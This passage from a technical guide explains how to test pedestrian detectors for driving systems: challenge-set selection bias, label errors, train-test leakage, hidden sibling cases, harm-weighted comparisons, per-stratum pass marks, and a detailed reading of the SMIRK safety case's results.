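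For detector A, this gives about 2,100 corner cases and 7,900 ordinary encounters. If the encounters are independent, the standard error is 1.0 percentage point for the corner-case miss rate and 0.11 percentage points for the field miss rate. If the team also wants separate results for ten kinds of corner case, each kind has only about 210 encounters and a standard error of around three percentage points. The team then has to choose the few kinds that most need a precise result, or find money for more labels.

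## Keeping a set of hard cases informative

A stratified test set gives a fair estimate of the miss rate because the team draws the cases in each stratum at random. A challenge set contains cases that are difficult or that some model got wrong, so a model's score depends partly on how the team chose them. The set also becomes less informative with use, because developers study the failures and train on them.

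### How selection changes the score

Suppose two image classifiers each get 100 of 1,000 images wrong, and 50 of these errors are on the same images. Their accuracy then depends on which images the team keeps:

| Images in the test set | Number | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| Errors of model 1 | 100 | 0% | 50% |
| Errors of model 2 | 100 | 50% | 0% |
| Errors of either model | 150 | 33% | 33% |

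The models are equally good, but each scores 0% on its own errors and 50% on the other's. The same thing happens when a team collects the failures of its current detector and tests the next version on them. An update that only moves half the errors to other images would appear to fix half the failures, and the team would miss the new errors because it never collected those images.

Pooling the errors of both models treats those two equally, but it doesn't treat a third model the same way. If an equally good third model made only 60 of its 100 errors on the 150 pooled images, it would score 60% on them, while the other two would each score 33%. To compare models fairly, a team needs cases chosen without using any of the models being compared. Using a separate model as a filter still puts models that resemble it at a disadvantage.

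### Label errors among the failures

Collecting the examples a model gets wrong also collects labelling mistakes. Suppose a model decides whether each of 10,000 images contains a pedestrian, and 100 of the labels are wrong. If the model gets 5% of the images wrong, it makes 495 real errors on the 9,900 correctly labelled images. It also answers correctly on 95 of the 100 mislabelled images, but these count as failures because the answers contradict the labels. About 16% of the 590 apparent failures are therefore label errors.

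The share rises as the model improves:

| Model's error rate | Real errors found | Label errors found | Share of label errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 495 | 95 | 16% |
| 1% | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 91% |

If the team put all 590 failures of the first model into a challenge set without checking them, a perfect model would score only 84%, because 16% of the labels would be wrong. If reviewers caught nine in ten of these errors, the share of wrong labels would fall to about 2%. The reviewers should not see the model's answer, which could sway them on unclear images. They should also check some images where the model's answer matched the label, because a model trained on similar labels may have learned the same mistakes.

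### Sets that a model helped to choose

ImageNet-A is a challenge set of 7,500 images for image classifiers. To build it, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded photographs of 200 kinds of object from websites such as Flickr and iNaturalist. They kept an image only if two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network, both misclassified all ten crops of it and gave the correct class no more than 15% confidence. They also limited how often the same confusion could appear, such as a Persian cat mistaken for a lynx, and chose clear images by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the filter and the researchers kept 80.

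Classifiers usually reach at least 90% on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people reach about 90% on ImageNet-A. The researchers measured far lower scores for these networks, the last of which they added in a later version of the paper:

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| New ResNet-50 | 2.2% |
| ResNet-152, a deeper version | 6.1% |
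| ResNet-50 with about 14 million extra training images | 11.4% |
| DeiT-base, a transformer | 28.2% |

The new ResNet-50 was not used to select the images but still failed on almost all of them. It would have done much better if it shared only half its errors with the model used for selection, so ImageNet-A reveals weaknesses that many networks have in common. The transformer's lead is harder to interpret, because the transformer may be more robust or may simply fail on different images from ResNet-50. A second set filtered by a transformer would help to distinguish these explanations.

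These scores are from networks that are several years old, so they do not indicate how current models perform. Comparisons with newer models also need care, because the photographs came from public websites and may be in the training data of any model trained on web images.

In *CODA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) used a similar filter to find unusual objects in driving data. For ONCE, a dataset of a million scenes, they grouped lidar points into objects and discarded points at ground level. A network removed background such as buildings and vegetation, and a detector trained on millions of similar scenes removed the objects it recognised. People inspected the remaining 10% of scenes and kept 1,057. The researchers added scenes chosen by hand from two smaller datasets, giving CODA 1,500 scenes and 5,937 labelled objects.

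CODA's main score is *average recall*, the proportion of labelled objects that a detector finds, averaged over increasingly strict limits on how closely its boxes must match the labels. The best detector in 2022 scored 12.8% on CODA and 40.4% on ordinary images from the dataset it was trained on. But more than 90% of CODA's objects belong to uncommon classes, such as dogs, strollers and traffic cones. Many of the detectors had never learned to report these classes, so a low score partly reflects the list of classes in their training data.

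CODA cannot measure false alarms either. It labels only the unusual objects that could obstruct the vehicle, so a correct detection of an ordinary parked car would count as a false alarm. Li and colleagues therefore report recall alone, which favours detectors that report many objects. Two detectors trained on the same data scored 11.9% and 8.3%, but the first reported an average of 86 boxes per image and the second 21. When both were limited to ten boxes, they scored 5.4% and 5.5%.

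The filter also determines which hazards can enter the set. It discards lidar points at ground level, so it would probably miss a hole in the road or a flat sheet of metal. Only 9% of CODA's scenes are at night and 4% are in rain, so a good result on CODA would be weak evidence of good performance in either condition.

### Sets chosen by rules or made by editing

A team can define difficult situations in advance to avoid selecting only the cases where a particular detector fails. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo dataset built this way. Waymo used rules and a multimodal language model to search driving logs for situations such as construction zones, debris on the road and vehicles cutting in. In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving, the search selected 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, which left 0.03% of the original distance.

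The 0.03% figure depends on the rules as well as on the traffic. The rules use labels generated by Waymo's software, including object detections, so they can miss an event if the software missed the object involved. Staff added some scenes by hand, which would recover a few of the missed events. The true share of difficult situations could therefore be higher, and a team should check a random sample of the logs before using 0.03% as the share in real driving.

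The dataset is for systems that turn camera images directly into a vehicle's path. It has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, with 2,037 for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. Experts rated three possible paths from 0 to 10 at selected moments, and a system scores higher the more closely its path matches the ones they preferred. A poor score can mean either that the system missed an object or that it recognised the object and chose badly.

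Waymo withheld the last eight seconds of each test segment and the experts' ratings for the test set. Some cities appear only in the test data, which makes it harder for a system to succeed by remembering streets. Developers can still train on the categories of difficult situation that appear in the test. *HERMES* (2026) added descriptions of such situations to the training and validation segments before testing its driving system, which uses vision-language models, on the benchmark. A good result on this test is evidence that a system can handle new events of known kinds, but much weaker evidence that it can handle kinds nobody has listed.

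*ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) added artificial hazards to real scenes. It paired 850 scenes from nuScenes with 21 kinds of hazard, such as a pedestrian emerging from behind an obstacle or a collapsed road surface. A vision-language model classed 3,446 of the 17,850 combinations as suitable. An image editor inserted the hazards, and an automated review accepted 3,181 of the results. People inspected 168 of these and rejected five. At that rate, about 95 of the 3,181 may be faulty, but the sample is small and the number could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 220.

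They tested seven *planners*, systems that choose the vehicle's path, on each scene with and without the hazard. The *unsafe rate* is the proportion of edited scenes in which the planned path enters the hazard region. *Clearance compliance* is zero for such a path and rises with the path's distance from the hazard, reaching 100% at the required distance.

| Planner | Unsafe rate | Clearance compliance |
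|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 78.1% | 21.0% |
| Impromptu VLA | 78.9% | 19.6% |
| LightEMMA | 79.5% | 18.7% |
| VAD | 80.3% | 13.9% |
| AutoVLA | 81.9% | 10.4% |
| OmniDrive | 83.4% | 9.5% |
| DrivoR | 92.1% | 4.9% |

All seven planners usually chose a path into the hazard, but these figures are not crash rates, because the hazards have no known frequency and each test covers a single planned path without letting the vehicle move and react again. A planner can also pass by luck if its original path already avoided where the hazard appeared. To detect this, a team could check whether the path planned for the unedited scene also avoids the hazard region.

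The test cases are modified versions of nuScenes scenes, and many developers train planners on nuScenes. A planner may therefore have trained on the original version of a test scene and learned the path that the human driver took. It might then follow that path into a hazard that it would have avoided on an unfamiliar road. The test cases are also related to one another, because an average of nearly four come from each of the 850 scenes.

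Luo and colleagues also gave a vision-language model written reminders about possible hazards, which raised its accuracy in choosing a driving strategy from 51.9% to 70.7%. Another model produced the reminders from the scene and the benchmark's own list of hazard types, without information about which hazard was present. The method might help less with a hazard missing from the list.

### A fix that did not carry over

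Training a model on the failures a team has found does not always fix them. Hendrycks and colleagues further trained a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A, about 6,000 images, and tested it on the remaining 20%. Its accuracy was below 2%, no better than the original network's 2.2%. Even when the network could give five answers for each image, the correct one was among them less than 5% of the time.

One likely reason is that the failures had little in common. The training part contained about 30 images per class, and the researchers had deliberately limited repeated confusions. A network could learn that one green dragonfly is not a banana without getting better at recognizing other dragonflies. ResNet-50 may also have lacked the capacity to learn better features, since changing the network's design improved the score far more.

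This is a single result for an old classifier, but Jiang and colleagues also found that a detector's errors made poor training data. Tsujimoto's search for two specific classes, by contrast, helped. A team that wants to fix a failure should therefore look for other examples of the same situation instead of adding the detector's latest errors.

### Why verification data must stay hidden

Even when training on failures helps, those cases can no longer show how well the model handles new ones. Hawkins and colleagues give this as the reason for hiding verification data from developers. Developers who know about a particular failure can add it to the training data and find a model that avoids it, but that model may still fail in other situations of the same kind.

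Developers can make a hard case less informative without meaning to. Suppose a detector misses a person carrying a mattress, and its developers add 300 frames of that scene to the training data. The next version detects the person, perhaps because it has learned to recognise that street or that blue mattress. Under the definition in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, the scene is no longer a corner case, but people carrying doors or large boxes may be as hard to detect as before.

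Even when the test images are hidden, detailed descriptions of every failure can let developers train for those specific cases. If developers learn that the detector missed "a man with a blue mattress on Mill Road at dusk", they could stage almost the same scene. If they learn only that it missed four of 30 pedestrians carrying large objects, they still know what to work on but have to find their own examples. Hawkins and colleagues want verification to be more independent of development when the model is more critical, which can mean assigning verification to different engineers or a different team.

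### Leakage between training and test data

Test cases can also reach the training data by accident, which is called *data leakage*. For *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten engineers at one carmaker. The six who prepared data or built and tested models had all encountered leakage, in some cases in academic or personal projects. The two system designers and two verification engineers recalled no specific example, although one verification engineer said that repeatedly re-splitting the data causes leakage, because it leaves no test set that the model has never seen.

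The most common cause was random splitting. One engineer had pooled the images from several vehicles and randomly assigned 70% to training and 30% to validation. With video, this puts frames of the same event in both sets. If an event lasts ten frames and each frame has a 70% chance of going to training, it ends up in both sets 97% of the time.

Suppose a detector misses 5% of pedestrians in events that it has partly seen in training and 30% in new events. If the training and test sets contain frames from the same events, the measured miss rate would be close to 5%, and the team would greatly underestimate failures on the road. Corner cases are especially prone to this problem because all the examples of a rare condition may come from only one or two drives. One engineer became suspicious when a model did unexpectedly well in scenarios for which the team had little data.

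The engineers look for leakage by comparing images and locations. Some use a pretrained network to turn each image into a list of numbers, then search for images with similar lists. This finds near-duplicates but can miss a match when two vehicles pass the same junction in opposite directions, a case one engineer had encountered. The two views look different, although they may include the same parked cars. GPS positions would reveal the match.

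Several engineers recommended splitting data by time and place, and one wanted a permanent evaluation set from locations that do not appear in the training data. Babu and colleagues did not measure how much leakage changed any model's score. The engineers said their teams found the industrial cases of leakage during pilots or feasibility studies, well before production, but this is weak reassurance because they could report only the leakage that somebody noticed.

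### Splitting by drive, place and event

To prevent leakage, a team can record the drive, place and event for every frame before it splits the data. Frames that share any of the three should go in the same set. These links can form chains: if drives 1 and 2 pass the same crossing, and drives 2 and 3 pass the same school, all three drives belong in the same set. In a fleet that works in one city, such chains may connect almost all the data.

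The team can break the chains by reserving some districts and some days for testing. If it reserves 20% of each, and recordings are spread evenly, the data divide as follows:

| | Other days | Reserved days |
|---|---|---|
| Other districts | 64%, for training | 16% |
| Reserved districts | 16% | 4%, for verification |

Discarding the remaining 32% would lose useful data, especially if it contains corner cases, so the team can use these recordings for internal tests instead. Recordings from reserved districts on other days test the detector in new places, and recordings from other districts on reserved days test it in new weather and traffic. The team must keep both parts out of training, because each shares either places or days with the verification data.

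The reserved districts also have to be representative of where customers drive. If customers drive mostly in the centre, a quiet suburb will provide independent but unrepresentative verification data. Choosing several smaller districts with different kinds of road reduces this problem, although more vehicles will cross the boundaries between training and test areas. The team can leave out a strip of recordings along each boundary so that the same building or parked vehicle does not appear in both the training and test data.

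### Hidden siblings and regression tests

When the detector fails in a new way, the team should collect *siblings*, or other cases of the same class, and hide some of them before anyone tries to fix the problem. For people carrying large objects, it might find or stage 60 separate events with different people, objects and streets. It then assigns 30 at random to the developers and keeps 30 hidden. Suppose the detector misses 18 in each half before retraining. Two possible results afterwards are:

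| Missed pedestrians | Before | After, result 1 | After, result 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 exposed events | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 hidden events | 18 | 16 | 5 |

In both results, the detector finds almost everyone in the exposed events. The hidden events show that in the first result it has mostly learned the exposed scenes, while in the second it has improved on the whole class. If the team had given the developers all 60 events, it could not have told the two results apart.

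The team should assign events to the exposed and hidden halves at random. If it exposed the 30 events on which the detector had failed most clearly and hid the rest, the halves would differ in difficulty from the start. It should also keep each event whole and put separate stagings that share an actor or mattress in the same half.

The exposed events remain useful as *regression tests*, which the team repeats on every new version to check whether an old fault has returned. A detector trained on a case should normally pass it, so a failure deserves investigation. The training run might have left out part of the data, or a change to the network might have weakened it on that class. A pass provides little evidence about new cases, so the team should report regression results separately from the miss rate on hidden cases.

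If a regression set contains only past misses, a detector could pass every test by reporting pedestrians more readily, even though it would also raise more false alarms. The team should therefore add past false alarms, such as the person on the cab advertisement, and matching scenes without a person, such as a mattress leaning against a wall.

### Replenishing the hidden set

A hidden test set shrinks whenever developers examine one of its failures in detail. If a team has 400 hidden corner cases and shows developers ten after each monthly release, it exposes 120 a year, or 30% of the set. A fleet that records 100 new corner cases a year could not replace them, even if none were used for training. The team would have to reveal fewer cases, stage more cases, or accept less precise results from a smaller set.

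A team can keep a set of hard cases informative for longer by reporting only the number of misses in each stratum and revealing individual cases only when the cause is unclear or the danger is serious. Once a developer has seen a case, the team should move it, along with any other recordings of the same event, to the development data and the regression tests.

The team can choose the replacements by a fixed rule that does not use the detector's output, such as random sampling from all recordings of pedestrians at night in rain. This yields both cases that the detector handles correctly and cases that it misses, and both belong in a test of that stratum. The replacements should not be only the current detector's latest failures, because the next version would then look better even if it were no better overall.

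New cases can also change the difficulty of the set, so the team should keep the old version of the detector and run it on the new cases whenever it wants to compare results across years. Suppose the old version missed 12% of pedestrians in last year's hidden set, and the new version misses 15% in this year's. If the old version misses 20% in this year's set, the new version is better, even though its miss rate is higher than last year's result.

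Developers can fit a model to a hidden set by testing on it repeatedly, even if they never see its images. Suppose 20 versions of a detector all have a true miss rate of 10%, and the team tests each on the same 500 hidden cases. If their chance errors were independent, the best-scoring version would appear to miss about 7.5% on average. The effect would usually be smaller, because related versions fail on many of the same cases, but the team would still be choosing a version partly by luck. It should compare versions on the internal test data and test only the one it intends to release on the hidden set.

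The team needs to record every use of a hidden test set. AMLAS requires a verification log that documents how the team kept test data from the developers. For each test, the team can also log the model version, the cases, the results that developers received and any changes they made afterwards. If a hidden set has influenced several rounds of changes, the team should treat it as development data and verify the final model on cases that did not influence those changes.

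## Judging whether the results are good enough

After testing, a team has a miss rate for each stratum, an estimated field miss rate and a count of false alarms. These results often favour different detectors. Detector A misses fewer pedestrians overall, while detector B misses far fewer in corner cases, so the team has to decide how much each kind of error matters.

### Weighing misses by harm

Suppose that a miss in a corner case does h times as much harm, on average, as an ordinary miss. With the two detectors' miss rates and a field share of 1%, the expected harm per encounter, counted in ordinary misses, is

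detector A: 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.30 × h = 0.0099 + 0.003h

detector B: 0.99 × 0.015 + 0.01 × 0.10 × h = 0.01485 + 0.001h

The two are equal when 0.002h = 0.00495, which gives h = 2.475. Detector A does less harm below that value and detector B above it. For any pair of detectors like these, with p as the field share of corner cases,

break-even h = (1 − p)/p × increase in ordinary miss rate ÷ decrease in corner-case miss rate.

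The team only has to judge whether h is above or below the break-even point. A corner-case miss could do more harm, for example, because the driver is also unlikely to see a pedestrian in the dark and so brakes late or not at all.

The field share matters just as much. The break-even value of h is 4.975 at a share of 0.5% and 1.225 at 2%. A team that puts h at 3 would therefore choose A if corner cases make up 0.5% of encounters and B if they make up 1%.

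Sampling error also makes the break-even point uncertain. In 7,900 ordinary encounters, A misses about 79 pedestrians and B about 119. If the team tests each detector on a separate sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.15 to 0.85 percentage points, and the break-even value could be anywhere from 0.8 to 4.2. Testing both on the same encounters is more precise. If both detectors miss 60 of the same pedestrians, the break-even range narrows to between 1.4 and 3.6, because those 60 encounters no longer add noise to the comparison.

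### Adding false alarms

In the hypothetical training experiment above, detector A raised 20 false alarms per 10,000 km and detector B raised 38. To combine these with the misses, the team needs to know how often the vehicle meets pedestrians. At one encounter per kilometre, 100,000 encounters take 100,000 km:

| In 100,000 encounters | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary misses | 990 | 1,485 |
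| Corner-case misses | 300 | 100 |
| False alarms | 200 | 380 |
| Harm from misses, with h = 3 | 1,890 | 1,785 |
| Harm including false alarms, each equal to one ordinary miss | 2,090 | 2,165 |

Detector B is better if only misses count, but counting false alarms as well makes detector A better. If a false alarm does f times the harm of an ordinary miss, the break-even value of h becomes 2.475 + 0.9f. In a city centre with ten encounters per kilometre, the same number of encounters takes only 10,000 km, and the break-even value falls to 2.475 + 0.09f. With f = 1 and h = 3, detector B is then better again.

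Only false alarms that would make the car brake should count here, not a pedestrian falsely detected far from the road. The hazard analysis in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* rates a missed pedestrian as more severe than needless emergency braking, but the driver can still brake for the pedestrian. Needless emergency braking can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it.

Before rejecting B for its false alarms, the team should try a stricter detection threshold, which would reduce false alarms but lose some of B's advantage in corner cases. A fair comparison uses each detector's best threshold, chosen on the internal test data with the same values of h and f.

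### One score or several pass marks

A single weighted score can hide a loss for one group behind a gain for another. Suppose wheelchair users account for 50 of 100,000 encounters, and an update makes the detector miss 30 of them instead of five but find 100 more ordinary pedestrians. If missing a wheelchair user counts as three times as harmful as missing an ordinary pedestrian (h = 3), the total harm falls by 25, although the detector now misses 60% of wheelchair users.

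Developers may also be scoring models with weights they never chose. YOLOv5, the detector the SMIRK team used, selects the best version of a model by a weighted score. By default, 10% of the weight goes to average precision at 50% overlap between predicted and true boxes, and 90% goes to the mean of average precision at ten overlap limits from 50% to 95%. This favours models that draw boxes tightly, though tighter boxes may do little to prevent a collision. The SMIRK team used only the first measure, to keep the score easy to interpret.

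Separate pass marks for each stratum make such losses visible. Detector A exceeds a 15% limit on the corner-case miss rate, and detector B exceeds a 1.2% limit on the ordinary miss rate. The detector trained with 10% corner cases in the hypothetical experiment meets both limits, since it missed 14% of corner cases and 1.1% of ordinary cases. Pass marks don't rank the detectors that meet them, so the team can choose among those by weighted harm.

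Each pass mark needs a rule for uncertain results. Suppose the limit is a 5% miss rate, and a detector fails only if the data show with 95% confidence that it exceeds that limit. It could then miss three of 20 pedestrians and still pass, because a detector with a true miss rate of 5% would do at least that badly about 8% of the time. This rule makes the strata with the fewest examples the easiest to pass. A safer rule passes the detector only if the data show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 5%. Under that rule, even a detector that misses no one needs at least 59 encounters to pass.

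With many strata, a good detector is likely to fail somewhere by chance. If it is acceptable in all of 20 independent strata, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing it, the chance of at least one wrong failure is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

To reduce this to about 5%, the team must lower the chance in each stratum to 0.25%. Relaxing the pass marks would do this but would also let unsafe detectors through, so collecting more data is better. If a detector's true miss rate is 3% and the limit is 5%, the team needs about 1,750 encounters per stratum instead of about 1,000.

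Wrong passes do not accumulate in this way if the detector has to pass every stratum. A detector that is unacceptable in one stratum has at most a 5% chance of passing there, and so at most the same chance of passing overall. A second attempt on new cases raises this limit to almost 10%, so the team should decide before the test how many attempts it will allow.

### Weighting pixels by relevance

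Errors can also differ in importance within a single image. In semantic segmentation, intersection over union counts every wrong pixel equally, so an error in a distant hedge costs as much as one of the same size on a nearby child. Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues, in *What Does Really Count?*, propose a version that gives each wrong pixel i a weight w(i):

weighted score = correct pixels ÷ (correct pixels + sum of w(i) over the wrong pixels)

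The wrong pixels include those that the network missed and those that it assigned to the class by mistake. With 800 correct and 200 wrong pixels, the score is 80% if every weight is 1 and 67% if every weight is 2. Five criteria determine the weight:

- how many people are nearby in the image;
- how uncertain the network is;
- how unusual the location is for the predicted class;
- how soon the car would reach the object, at an assumed speed of 50 km/h;
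- how severe an injury the mistake could cause, with the highest costs for mistaking a person for road.

Breitenstein and colleagues tested a network on the validation images of Cityscapes and on corner cases that they had picked from these by hand:

| Images | Ordinary score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| All validation images | 80.23% | 80.35% |
| All selected corner cases | 74.12% | 72.33% |
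| Changed surroundings | 54.06% | 48.98% |
| Familiar objects in unusual numbers | 78.01% | 75.71% |
| Familiar objects in unusual places | 76.21% | 74.92% |
| Sensor hardware faults | 79.48% | 78.98% |
| Unfamiliar objects | 80.12% | 80.46% |
| Physical effects such as overexposure | 78.34% | 79.14% |

Weighting barely changed the score on the full set of validation images but lowered the corner-case score by 1.8 points. The score fell most for changed surroundings, which already had by far the lowest ordinary score. The selection contained only three examples of each type of corner case, so the small rises for unfamiliar objects and overexposure are weak evidence that these two types are harmless.

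In another test, the researchers replaced part of a person in the network's output with road. The image's ordinary score was 60.67%, close to the 61.47% average for a single validation image, while its weighted score was 56.03%. They do not give the weighted score before the change, so it is unclear how much of the gap between the two scores the change caused.

Two of the criteria make the measure unsuitable for choosing between models. The uncertainty criterion gives less weight to an error the more confident the network is, so a network that confidently labels a person as road is penalized less than one that makes the same error with less confidence. The location criterion depends on the predicted class, so two networks can receive different weights for the same pixel. A team comparing detectors should set the weights from the correct labels and distances and use the same weights for every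 detector. The team also needs an agreed scale of harm, but Breitenstein and colleagues say that research on a generally accepted one is ongoing.

### SMIRK's data and pass marks

The complete safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system, gives an example of pass marks. When the system's radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a camera-based detector checks whether the object is a pedestrian. An *out-of-distribution check* then rejects the image if it looks too different from the training data. The car brakes only if the detector finds a pedestrian and the check accepts the image. The system runs in a simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

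The developers deliberately kept the ODD small, limiting it to single-lane country roads in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, a maximum speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Their data requirements cover relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. For example, the images must show pedestrians at distances from 10 to 100 metres, at speeds from standing to 15 km/h and from all angles. No labelled box may be more than 10% larger than necessary in any dimension.

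All the data are simulated, as RISE's *SMIRK Dataset*, the public description by the Swedish research institute that led the project, also states. Eight human figures each appear in 616 scenarios, and five geometric shapes each appear in 20. The developers divided the figures among the three data sets:

| Data set | People | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Two men, one woman | Cylinder |
| Internal test | One man, one woman | Sphere, cone |
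| Verification | One woman, one child, one male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

With this split, the detector has not seen any of the pedestrian figures in the verification data, and engineers from a company not involved in its development led the verification. But the split also leaves no children in the development data. To support its claim of balance, the paper cites the proportions in the whole collection, which differ from those in the detector's training data. In the whole collection, 12.5% of the pedestrians are children, close to their 12% share of pedestrian deaths in Sweden.

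The strata include near and distant pedestrians, running and walking ones, men, women, children and "occluded" pedestrians, whose box touches the edge of the image. The main pass marks and results are below, with the detector alone first and the detector plus the check second:

| Requirement | Pass mark | Internal test data | Verification data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.0% / 95.9% | 96.1% / 94.4% |
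| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.28% / 0.31% | 0.18% / 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.42% / 0.012% | 0.21% / 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.21% / 0.24% | 0.13% / 2.3% |

The first row needs careful interpretation because the calculation divides by all images, including those without a pedestrian. On the verification data, the detector alone actually found 99.9% of the pedestrians within 80 metres.

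The detector alone failed the third requirement on both sets. The developers had chosen its threshold to keep false positives at 0.1% on development data, where the only shape was a cylinder. The detector then misclassified many cones, spheres and pyramids as people. In response, the developers counted the check as part of the component, which brought the false-positive rate well below the limit.

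### What the check costs

On the internal test data, the check removed 431 false positives within 80 metres and added 20 misses. On the verification data, it removed 307 false positives and added 2,762 misses, or about nine missed images for each false positive removed. About 92% of the added misses involved the construction worker, whose misses rose from 54 to 2,600. The check was trained on images of three people in ordinary clothes, so his work clothes probably led it to classify him as not a pedestrian.

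As with detectors A and B, the value of the check therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how often each kind of image occurs in the field. On this mix of images, a false positive would have to do nine times as much harm as a missed image to justify the check. But shapes appear in only 3% of the verification images, and nobody knows how often a real car would meet objects that the detector mistakes for people. Instead of making this calculation, the safety case compares each result with its own limit, and the miss rate of 3.2% is below the limit of 7%.

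Averages over images may also understate the problem. Once the check has rejected an object, the system keeps rejecting it in all later images, so the added misses could come in long runs in which the car never brakes for the pedestrian. The requirement on sequences should reveal such runs, but the paper states it inconsistently. The written requirement is that 99% of sequences have no more than one miss in five images, which allows 1% to fail, but the results use a limit of 3%. The component fails on 2.3% of sequences, which is within the 3% limit but above the 1% limit.

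The results for occluded pedestrians show that a good average can hide a weak stratum. In the verification data, the detector alone missed 165 of the 1,031 images of occluded pedestrians, or 16%, and with the check it missed 22%. The detector alone also missed exactly 165 images of pedestrians within 50 metres, so almost all of its errors at close range were probably at the edge of the image. Its miss rate within 50 metres was still only 0.18%, because occluded images make up at most about 1.1% of the images at that distance. The occluded stratum has no pass mark of its own, and it would have failed the 7% limit. The developers log the weakness as erroneous behaviour and describe it as expected.

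In a closer analysis of children, the component met the limits for this group too within 80 metres, finding 99.4% of them. It missed children in 24% of the images where they were more than 80 metres away, but the paper treats that distance as outside the operational design domain (ODD).

Finally, the developers ran the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians. It braked at the first possible moment in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. The system never braked in 13 scenarios with shapes or in 13 slightly altered versions of them. Even if these 26 runs were a random sample of encounters with shapes, they would show only that the system brakes needlessly in fewer than about 11% of such encounters.

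The developers conclude that the evidence is sufficient for SMIRK's small ODD, but the results support only the narrower claim that the component meets most of its stated limits for a few simulated people on empty roads. The developers point out that the simulator contains only what a script adds. The false-positive results are therefore weak evidence about roads with animals, signs and bushes.

### Contents of the evaluation report

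SMIRK's weaknesses are visible because its developers published the counts for each stratum, with and without the check. An evaluation report that gave only the comparison with the pass marks would have hidden them. For detector B, tested on 7,900 ordinary encounters and 2,100 corner cases, the report could include these entries:

| Item | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|
| Field estimate | Misses 1.6% of pedestrians (95% interval 1.3% to 1.9%) |
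| Ordinary encounters | 119 misses in 7,900, or 1.5% (1.2% to 1.8%) |
| Corner cases | 210 misses in 2,100, or 10% (8.7% to 11.3%) |
| False alarms | 38 in 10,000 km (27 to 52) |
| Field share of corner cases | 1%, plausibly 0.5% to 2%, which puts the field estimate between 1.54% and 1.67% |
| Exclusions | 60 corner cases with disputed labels; if all were misses, the corner-case rate would be 12.5% |
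| Known gaps | No wheelchair users in fog; only three drives in snow |

The intervals assume independent encounters, so the team should widen them if many encounters come from the same drives. The report should also give the results for each kind of corner case, the detection threshold, the pass marks and the date the team set them. If a later component can reject detections, as in SMIRK, the report should give results with and without that component.

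Readers also need to see which data support which claim. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend linking each safety requirement and each part of the ODD to data requirements, and linking those requirements to evidence that the data meet them. If the ODD includes night driving, for example, a reader should be able to find how many night encounters the team tested and how many pedestrians the detector missed in them. If the team tested no night encounters, it should list that as a known gap instead of leaving it out.

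### When to narrow the operational design domain

If a stratum fails, the team can collect more training data or remove the condition from the ODD. Collecting more data makes sense when the training set contains few similar cases and adding more still lowers the miss rate on hidden cases. Removing the condition makes more sense when the sensors do not capture enough information, several rounds of new data have brought no improvement, or the condition is too rare to test adequately.

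Limiting a car's speed can make a detector's results good enough. At SMIRK's maximum speed of 70 km/h, a car covers about 78 metres in four seconds, so the system rarely has to recognise a stationary pedestrian more than 80 metres away. At 90 km/h, the car would cover 100 metres in that time, and the detector would have to work at distances where it missed 24% of the images of children.

Narrowing the ODD protects people only if the vehicle can recognise when it is reaching the limit and respond in time. The vehicle can measure its own speed and may be able to detect thick fog and slow down or hand over to the driver, but it cannot keep particular pedestrians off the road. SMIRK's requirements cover only upright pedestrians, but someone could fall in front of the car. A team that excludes such people from its requirements improves its test results without reducing the danger, and should report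 the exclusion as a known gap.

The team then has to recalculate the field shares for the remaining conditions and check the pass marks again. It should also test encounters near the new limit, such as when fog thickens as the car approaches a crossing, because the car will need a few seconds to detect the change and respond.
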